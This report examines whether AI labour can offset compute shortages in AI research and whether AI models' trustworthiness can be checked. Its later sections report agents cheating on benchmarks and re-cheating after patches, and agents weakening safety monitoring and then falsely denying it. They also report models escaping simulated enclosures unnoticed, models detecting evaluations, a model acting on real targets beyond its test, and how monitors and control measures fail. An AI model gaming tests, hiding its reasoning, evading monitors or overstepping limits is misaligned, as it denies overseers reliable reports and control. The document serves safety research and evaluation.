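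σ hardly matters for small increases in labour. Doubling labour raises output by between 33 and 46 percent in every row, but with a hundred times the labour, output is 15 times higher in the bottom row than in the top one. A lab could therefore add AI researchers and see its output rise for a while without knowing whether it was about to level off.

### A year without new chips

Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli also uses, sets σ at 1, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Greenblatt was asking what would follow if Anthropic's AI really made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where technical staff had no AI help but did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. Greenblatt thought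 it very unlikely that the company's AI helped this much.

Greenblatt estimates that even quadrupling research labour would make a lab's overall progress only about 1.75 times as fast. The extra labour would multiply research output by 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, but part of the lab's progress comes from growing training compute, which extra labour doesn't speed up.

The same weights can be used to estimate how much AI labour would have to add to make up for a compute shortage. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are illustrations and not Greenblatt's own. Suppose a lab expected its experiment compute to quadruple in a year, about the growth rate You found for Anthropic's compute spending, but it stays flat. Research output ends the year at 54 percent of what it would have been. To make up the difference, the lab needs 4<sup>0.45/0.55</sup>, or about 3.1, times as much labour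 as it had planned. After two such years it needs nearly ten times as much, and after three years 30 times.

With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the lab can't always make up the difference, because even unlimited labour only doubles output. If the lab had planned to quadruple both its labour and its experiments, it can reach at most half the output it planned.

So far the extra labour has cost no chips, but AI researchers and experiments compete for the same stock, which is why Cunningham and colleagues count the two uses separately. Take a lab where AI does all the research, and write its labour as

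$$L = b \times K$$

where $K$ is the compute that runs the AI researchers and $b$ is how much useful work they do with each unit of it. If the lab can't increase $K$, it can still increase $b$ by making its models cheaper to run or better at research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes its title from these two routes. At Greenblatt's weights, each doubling of $b$ raises output by a factor of 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, with no new chips at all.

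Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling of $b$ takes 1.3 times as much research as the last, a lab with 1.46 times the output completes it sooner. If it takes 1.6 times as much, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

A lab could also move chips from experiments to running AI researchers. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Suppose that this 12 percent ran the AI researchers, that they did all the research, and that the other 88 percent went to experiments. Doubling the researchers' share to 24 percent would raise output by 37 percent. The best split, 55 percent for researchers and 45 percent for experiments,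 would raise it by 71 percent. The actual gain would be smaller, because people still do much of the work, and a lab can make this change only once. Even a 71 percent gain would not quite make up for one year without the expected fourfold growth in experiment compute.

At σ = 1, a lab can get through a short freeze by reallocating chips, but to get through a long one it needs its AI researchers to improve, or to use less compute, by a factor of about three every year.

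### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to measure σ for AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The dataset has 27 observations, one per lab for each year with available data.

Their method relies on prices. If a lab tries to keep its costs down, then

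$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage of a researcher and $r$ is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A lab that responds by using four times as much compute per employee has a σ of 2. One that doesn't change its mix at all has a σ of 0.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between labour and compute, which means they are strong substitutes.

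Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which replaces a lab's compute with the number of experiments it can run near the frontier's scale. They did this because researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about frontier models as those models grow. They estimated a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, labour and frontier-scale experiments are close to perfect complements, so adding researchers would barely make up for scarce compute.

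The estimates differ because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a test at a tenth of frontier scale costs ten times as much as before. The first model uses the price of compute, so the growing share of research budgets spent on it suggests that labs can swap one input for another. When the second model uses the price of an experiment instead, the growing share suggests that labs can't manage without experiments.

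Neither number deserves much confidence. The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments a constant, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

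The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. When the price of compute is calculated differently, the estimate falls to 0.89. The paper describes that result as qualitatively similar to the main one, but a σ of 0.89 makes the inputs complements in both models and puts a ceiling on progress.

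In Whitfill and Wu's theory, if σ is below 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips can produce ever-faster progress only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. They consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced ever-faster progress too.

All the data also come from before AI did much research, so they show how labs traded off hiring people against using more chips. An AI agent that can read every past experiment in an afternoon may replace compute in ways a new employee can't.

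### Reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

People who argue that compute will hold AI researchers back often take σ from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, had used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Davidson's note for Forethought converts such figures into a maximum speed, which is how much faster methods could improve if a lab had unlimited research labour but only today's compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.7 gives a maximum of about six times today's speed. The estimates Davidson had heard of ranged from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which gives maximums between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

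Davidson considers a maximum below ten implausible. With trillions of brilliant researchers, a lab could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop each one as soon as the answer was clear and optimise all its software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Davidson reached this view by thinking these options through and talking to AI researchers, so it is an informed guess about a situation nobody has seen.

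Some other objections concern how economists estimate σ. Their data usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while an explosion in AI research would change it by many factors of ten. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods σ comes out closer to 1, because firms have time to reorganise production to suit the inputs they have. Reorganising a factory takes years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

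Economists' estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, but AI labour can improve in quality and speed as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is even roughly right, better judgement would produce much more progress with the same chips.

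The objection most relevant to a chip shortage is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many tests at that level on the same chips. In the example of the lab where AI does all the research, such a method could double both labour and experiments, which would double output instead of raising it 1.46-fold.

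A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier's scale count, and that better methods don't let labs run more of them because the frontier moves too. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes this. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen a lot, but methods kept improving. This is a good argument against a σ near zero. It also casts doubt on the constant number of experiments in Whitfill and Wu's data.

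Small tests may not always be enough. Patel and Han's work on training data suggests that the heavy filtering of text that helps small models most may do little for large ones. A lab that relied only on small tests could adopt many such methods before it found out that they don't help large models much.

Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. With a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives 32 times today's output if σ is 1, but only ten times if it is 0.83. In spring 2025, Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. An explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware.

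A lab that only wants to get through a chip shortage needs much less than that. It has to replace a few doublings of compute, and over that range σ matters less than how fast AI labour is growing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how quickly it is growing comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

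METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. That argument is much harder to make when the internal models are included.

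When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also close to saturated and cover well-specified tasks, so scores on them may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Researchers told METR about "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. So whatever AI contributed came mostly from working with people.

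Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

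Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. But this forecast is about Anthropic, whose compute is growing very fast, so it doesn't show whether a lack of chips would slow the company's research if that growth stopped.

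### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

Better methods account for only part of progress, so if overall progress doubles in speed while training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast. If they accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they accounted for half, three times. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

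Better methods depend only partly on labour. With σ at 1 and equal weights, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. With Greenblatt's weights, it would take 3.5 to 7.4 times as much.

Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. After months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements and need more labour to hold the new pace. This brings the estimate to about tenfold, which Cotra calls very uncertain. That figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report, though they may be overestimating it.

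Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than giving each researcher ten assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

The estimate depends heavily on METR's headline figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as the data from all developers suggest, the same calculation implies that methods improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, with 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, before any adjustment for new ideas getting harder to find.

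If Cotra is right, though, σ must be above 0.5. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, no amount of labour could have made methods improve more than twice as fast with compute unchanged. This calculation assumes that experiment compute only kept to its old trend, which Tadepalli disputes.

### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had reason to give its faster researchers more chips, in proportion to AI's uplift. If labour and experiment compute both grow by a factor $k$, output at Greenblatt's weights grows by $k^{0.55} \times k^{0.45} = k$. AI labour then accounts for 55 percent of the growth and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labour and 36 percent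 to research compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a lab can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Some of METR's interviews fit Tadepalli's account well. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Another felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

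The weak point, which Tadepalli admits, is the assumption that extra compute costs the same however much a lab wants. In fact a lab has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and both get more painful as the amount grows. Suppose that when labour grows by a factor $k$, the lab raises experiment compute only by $k^x$. AI's share of the credit that it splits with compute is then

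$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45x}$$

With $x = 1$ this is 55 percent. To reach 80 percent, $x$ would have to be about 0.3. According to Barlark, that would happen only if the cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if a company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs weren't thinking about how to allocate compute every month.

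A sharply rising cost is more plausible than this suggests. Anthropic paid much more for chips at short notice in 2026 than under its long-term contracts. That may not amount to a 2.5-fold increase for every doubling, but it probably slowed the growth in experiments somewhat. If so, AI's share of the credit would be higher than 44 percent.

A higher weight on labour would also raise AI's share, but labs' spending suggests a lower one. Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labour's weight is below 0.55.

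METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly about what to credit to AI. METR might have credited AI with the extra experiments because they were worth running only once AI had made researchers faster. That fairly describes what caused the acceleration, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens in a shortage, because a lab without new chips would have to give up those extra experiments.

### If compute stopped growing

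Cotra's and Tadepalli's readings lead to different predictions about a freeze. Suppose AI made methods improve three times as fast over about a year. On Cotra's reading, research labour had to grow about tenfold, while on Tadepalli's, labour and experiment compute could each have grown about threefold beyond their old trend.

With Greenblatt's weights, a lab needs about 3.1 times as much labour to make up for each year in which experiment compute stays flat instead of quadrupling. If AI labour grew tenfold again during a freeze, the lab could make up for the missing experiments and still have about a threefold increase in labour left over to speed up its research. If AI labour grew only threefold, nearly all of the gain would go to making up for the missing experiments. The lab's training compute would also have stopped growing.

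Labour's weight matters almost as much as its growth. If the weight were 0.4 instead of 0.55, which is plausible given the spending data, the lab would need eight times as much labour to make up for each missing year. A tenfold gain would just about be enough, but a threefold gain would fall far short.

Both cases also make favorable assumptions about AI researchers. Their uplift in 2026 came partly from running more of them on a growing supply of chips and partly from better models, which also took compute to develop. During a freeze, a lab could run more AI researchers only by taking chips from other work, and its models would improve more slowly.

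If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration also can't show how large σ is. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, output grows by that factor whatever the value of σ, so Anthropic's record would look the same whether or not there was a hard ceiling just ahead. If Cotra is right, there is evidence that labour can partly replace compute, but it rests on a speedup that could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

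Whatever the size of the speedup, Anthropic's researchers use AI to try more ideas at once, which takes more compute. A lab without new chips would instead have to use AI to work out which experiments it could skip, and Anthropic's own test of Claude's suggestions indicates that Claude is not yet reliable at this.

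## Whether a model's trustworthiness can be checked before it is relied on

Anthropic could measure how well Claude picks experiments because it knew how each research session had ended. Much of the work that labs might hand to AI has no known outcome to check against. Labs can soon tell from a score whether a new training method is faster, but a mistake in an argument that a new model is safe may go unnoticed until the model does damage. A lab could therefore automate much of its capabilities research well before it could trust AI systems with alignment research.

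### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can tell whether it is any good:

| How people judge the work | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| A score improves | Lower loss on unseen text | Lower rates of flattery or cheating in tests |
| Experiments or proofs support it | Working out why a training method helps | Finding that a model punished for planning to cheat learns to hide its plans |
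| People think and argue about it | An overall plan for building AGI | A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use |

Carlsmith calls the work in the bottom row conceptual research. Work belongs there if nobody can test it in time, regardless of how much thought it takes. General relativity took a great deal of thought, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Philosophers and forecasters mostly can't check their conclusions in these ways when they need an answer, and their disagreements tend to persist.

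A lot of capabilities research falls in the top row, which makes it easier to automate. Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith expects people to judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. But a safety case always depends partly on judgement. A lab might argue that a model is safe because it committed no sabotage in 10,000 tests and the tests closely resemble real work. Anyone can count the tests, but the count doesn't show whether they are realistic enough, and people can disagree about that.

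AI can help people judge work beyond their own expertise. For example, two AI systems can argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them, or an AI can split a long argument into small steps for people to check one at a time. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far such methods can extend people's judgment. A large team of casual online workers would probably struggle to judge new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

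People can also assess how far to trust the model that did the work. If a model trained on easy physics problems does well on harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems nobody can check. As with a spot check, this evidence is weak if the model can tell which problems people will check.

### How automated alignment research could fail

Carlsmith sorts the most likely failures into three categories: evaluation, scheming and resources. Evaluation can fail even when a model isn't working against anyone. The model may flatter its reviewers by agreeing with them, cheat on the test they use to measure quality, or produce an argument they don't know how to judge.

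*Scheming* means that a model deceives or undermines the people overseeing it as part of a plan to gain power. A model that cheats on a test for a higher score may have no such plan. A scheming model could put hidden flaws into its safety research, or it could *sandbag*, which means deliberately doing worse work than it can. Reviewers would then have to meet a much higher standard, because scientists are fairly good at catching each other's honest mistakes, but physicists and biologists have never had to cope with large numbers of colleagues who secretly wanted their field to fail.

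In 2025 Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. The first models able to do expert-level alignment research might not scheme either, because a model can finish a limited task without long-term goals. If a model did scheme, people might still get useful work out of it by checking every result very thoroughly and blocking its other ways of doing harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would use it only until researchers found a way to rule out scheming.

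Even honest and capable models may lack the resources to do alignment research well. A lab might give them too little compute or staff attention, or more powerful models might arrive before they finish. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts to give feedback and few examples of excellent work for a model to learn from. A chip shortage would leave these models less compute but also delay the more powerful ones.

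### Using checkable work to secure the rest

Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that labs could automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI debates help readers find them. Such experiments can show whether an oversight method works when somebody already knows the answer, and automated researchers could run a great many of them.

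One objection is that capabilities research is easier to automate, so dangerous models could arrive before the plan is complete. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that cheating and flattery also spoil capabilities research. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to fix these problems, and the fixes may carry over to alignment. Unlike a failed training run, though, relying on a flawed safety case might not leave a lab the chance to try again.

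The commercial incentive also applies only to faults that labs notice. A lab loses money when cheating makes its product worse, but a subtle mistake in a safety argument costs it nothing until something goes wrong. The timing also looks bad, because by October 2026 AI had probably helped to double the pace of Anthropic's progress, while automated alignment researchers had succeeded mainly on benchmarks.

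### What AI alignment researchers have achieved

The clearest success so far is on a problem with a score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, so researchers study a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak model teaches a strong one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

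$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the strong student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $c$ is the student's accuracy after learning from correct answers instead. If $w$ is 60 percent, $c$ is 80 percent and $s$ is 75 percent, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between $w$ and $c$.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, or 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum, and people did not set their workflow.

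People still made many of the important decisions. They chose the problem and the measure of success, built the datasets, and removed the shortcuts they could foresee. They also gave each agent a different direction to explore. When they didn't, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of ideas and made slower progress.

The agents also cheated in several ways the researchers had not predicted. Some picked lucky results, and some obtained answers they were not supposed to have. When the researchers patched the test environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on entirely new data. When they tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, the better one worked on both, but the other failed on coding.

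The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but the original experiments used very small models, and methods that exploit the quirks of a small model may not work on a large one.

In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude work on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, they closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. The comparison favors Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one deception run, while the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score.

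In a test closer to what a lab would need, Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least as measured by benchmarks.

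Anthropic concedes that the benchmarks are only proxies. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. These experiments support the part of Carlsmith's plan that deals with measurable work, but they don't yet show that the plan helps people judge work that has no score.

Wen and colleagues say that designing good measures is becoming the main bottleneck as AI agents take over proposing and testing ideas. They can still understand the agents' methods, and checking a method takes far less time than inventing it. But they expect this to change if agents keep optimising only for scores.

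### Models that are harder to watch

Labs can also watch AI researchers while they work. Usually a second model reads what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down, then raises an alarm if something looks wrong. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.)

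Monitorability is getting worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated in May, when it drew on 25 expert interviews for the report behind *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

One of those properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands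 of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models omit content from their reasoning in normal use.

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer, unnamed model managed 32 percent, so the rate hasn't risen steadily. Mythos 5.2 also refused to try in 64 percent of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest enclosure, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

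These results weaken a reassuring conclusion from *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model to test the company's monitoring, and defeated it with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's planning notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring. That conclusion applies less to models that can do more of their planning without writing it down.

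AI agents can also weaken the monitoring itself. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

### Tests that models recognise

When AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI says its newer models can also often detect safety tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

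Anthropic trains its models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, and if they do, the suspicion does no harm. Researchers could check this by comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. But if the model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, only 40 runs in 1,000 are free of suspicion. If it misbehaved in 1 percent of such runs, those 40 would probably include no misbehavior.

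Anthropic has measured something closer to the effect of test awareness on behaviour. In 43 percent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for other recent models. But cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

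In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. So believing it was in a test may have made the model behave worse. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour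 as evidence of misalignment even when a model thinks nothing is real.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A lab could avoid most of this cheating by choosing a model with a low rate. But even at 0.8 percent, a lab that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating daily, and a random check of 100 tasks would miss all of them almost half the time. Measured rates can also be too low. UK AISI treats its own cheating figures as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some cases.

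### How much outside evaluators can learn

It is getting harder for labs to avoid the question of trust by arguing that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

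Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research also no longer distinguish between strong models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its risk report that August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

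METR had much better access when it examined the other rating. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra explains that Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause.

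Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the company's figures. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

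METR had also objected that the argument in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Later that year, METR found roughly that happening at Anthropic.

None of this shows much about how closely people inside the company supervise its agents. In Anthropic's September figures, AI led about a quarter of research work and did none of it entirely alone, but those figures measure who leads a task, not how carefully anyone checks the result. Chan and colleagues point out that existing data may not show whether oversight is keeping pace with automation.

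### What checking costs

Staff time is the most visible burden of checking a model. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June and that of Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September. A thorough outside check therefore takes about as long as Anthropic needs to produce its next version. METR's review of the July models came out in November, after Mythos 5.1 had replaced them.

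Quicker checks are much less thorough. METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and assigned several teams to improve its security. On 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

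The compute cost depends on how rare a failure the lab wants to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean runs suggest that the model misbehaves in less than 1 percent of cases, and 30,000 suggest less than one case in 10,000. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, 30,000 one-hour tests would cost $660,000. If each test were a research project that kept an agent busy for a week, they would cost about $110 million. Even that is only about 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. (These are rough figures, since frontier models and large experiments could cost much more per hour.)

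There is probably enough compute to monitor every agent too. AI-driven research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If monitors used a tenth as much compute as the agents they watched (an illustrative figure), monitoring would take another 1.2 percent.

Monitors save people a lot of reading. In Anthropic's follow-up experiment, a model read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work and found cheating attempts in 39 of them. A person could read those 39 in a few days, but wouldn't learn what the monitor missed. If people also read 300 of the unflagged transcripts and found no cheating, up to 1 percent of the remaining ones, or about 15, could still contain it.

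A severe shortage could make labs cut back on tests. None of the lapses described here had a shortage as its stated cause, though a lab that had dropped a check to save chips would have little reason to announce it. METR lacked hard enough tasks and permission to publish its evidence, and AISI stopped testing because its facilities weren't secure enough. The most serious lapse was at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left filters against biological weapons off for eleven months of conversations with contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the company hadn't noticed.

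### What unlimited chips would change

With unlimited chips, a lab could test each model many more times, use stronger models as monitors and study more of each model's internal workings. It could also run more AIs as alignment researchers, which Carlsmith's plan depends on. But it would also run more agents on everything else, which would create more work to check.

More chips allow more tests, but the formula above only describes how a model behaves in situations like those tests. If a model can detect tests and behaves differently in real work, 30,000 clean runs are no better than 300 as evidence about that work. More realistic tests would help, but designing them takes human judgement and knowledge of the cues the model uses to detect tests.

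More chips would also not give outsiders access to what labs keep secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see METR's unredacted report and subpoena Anthropic for whatever else the company knows.

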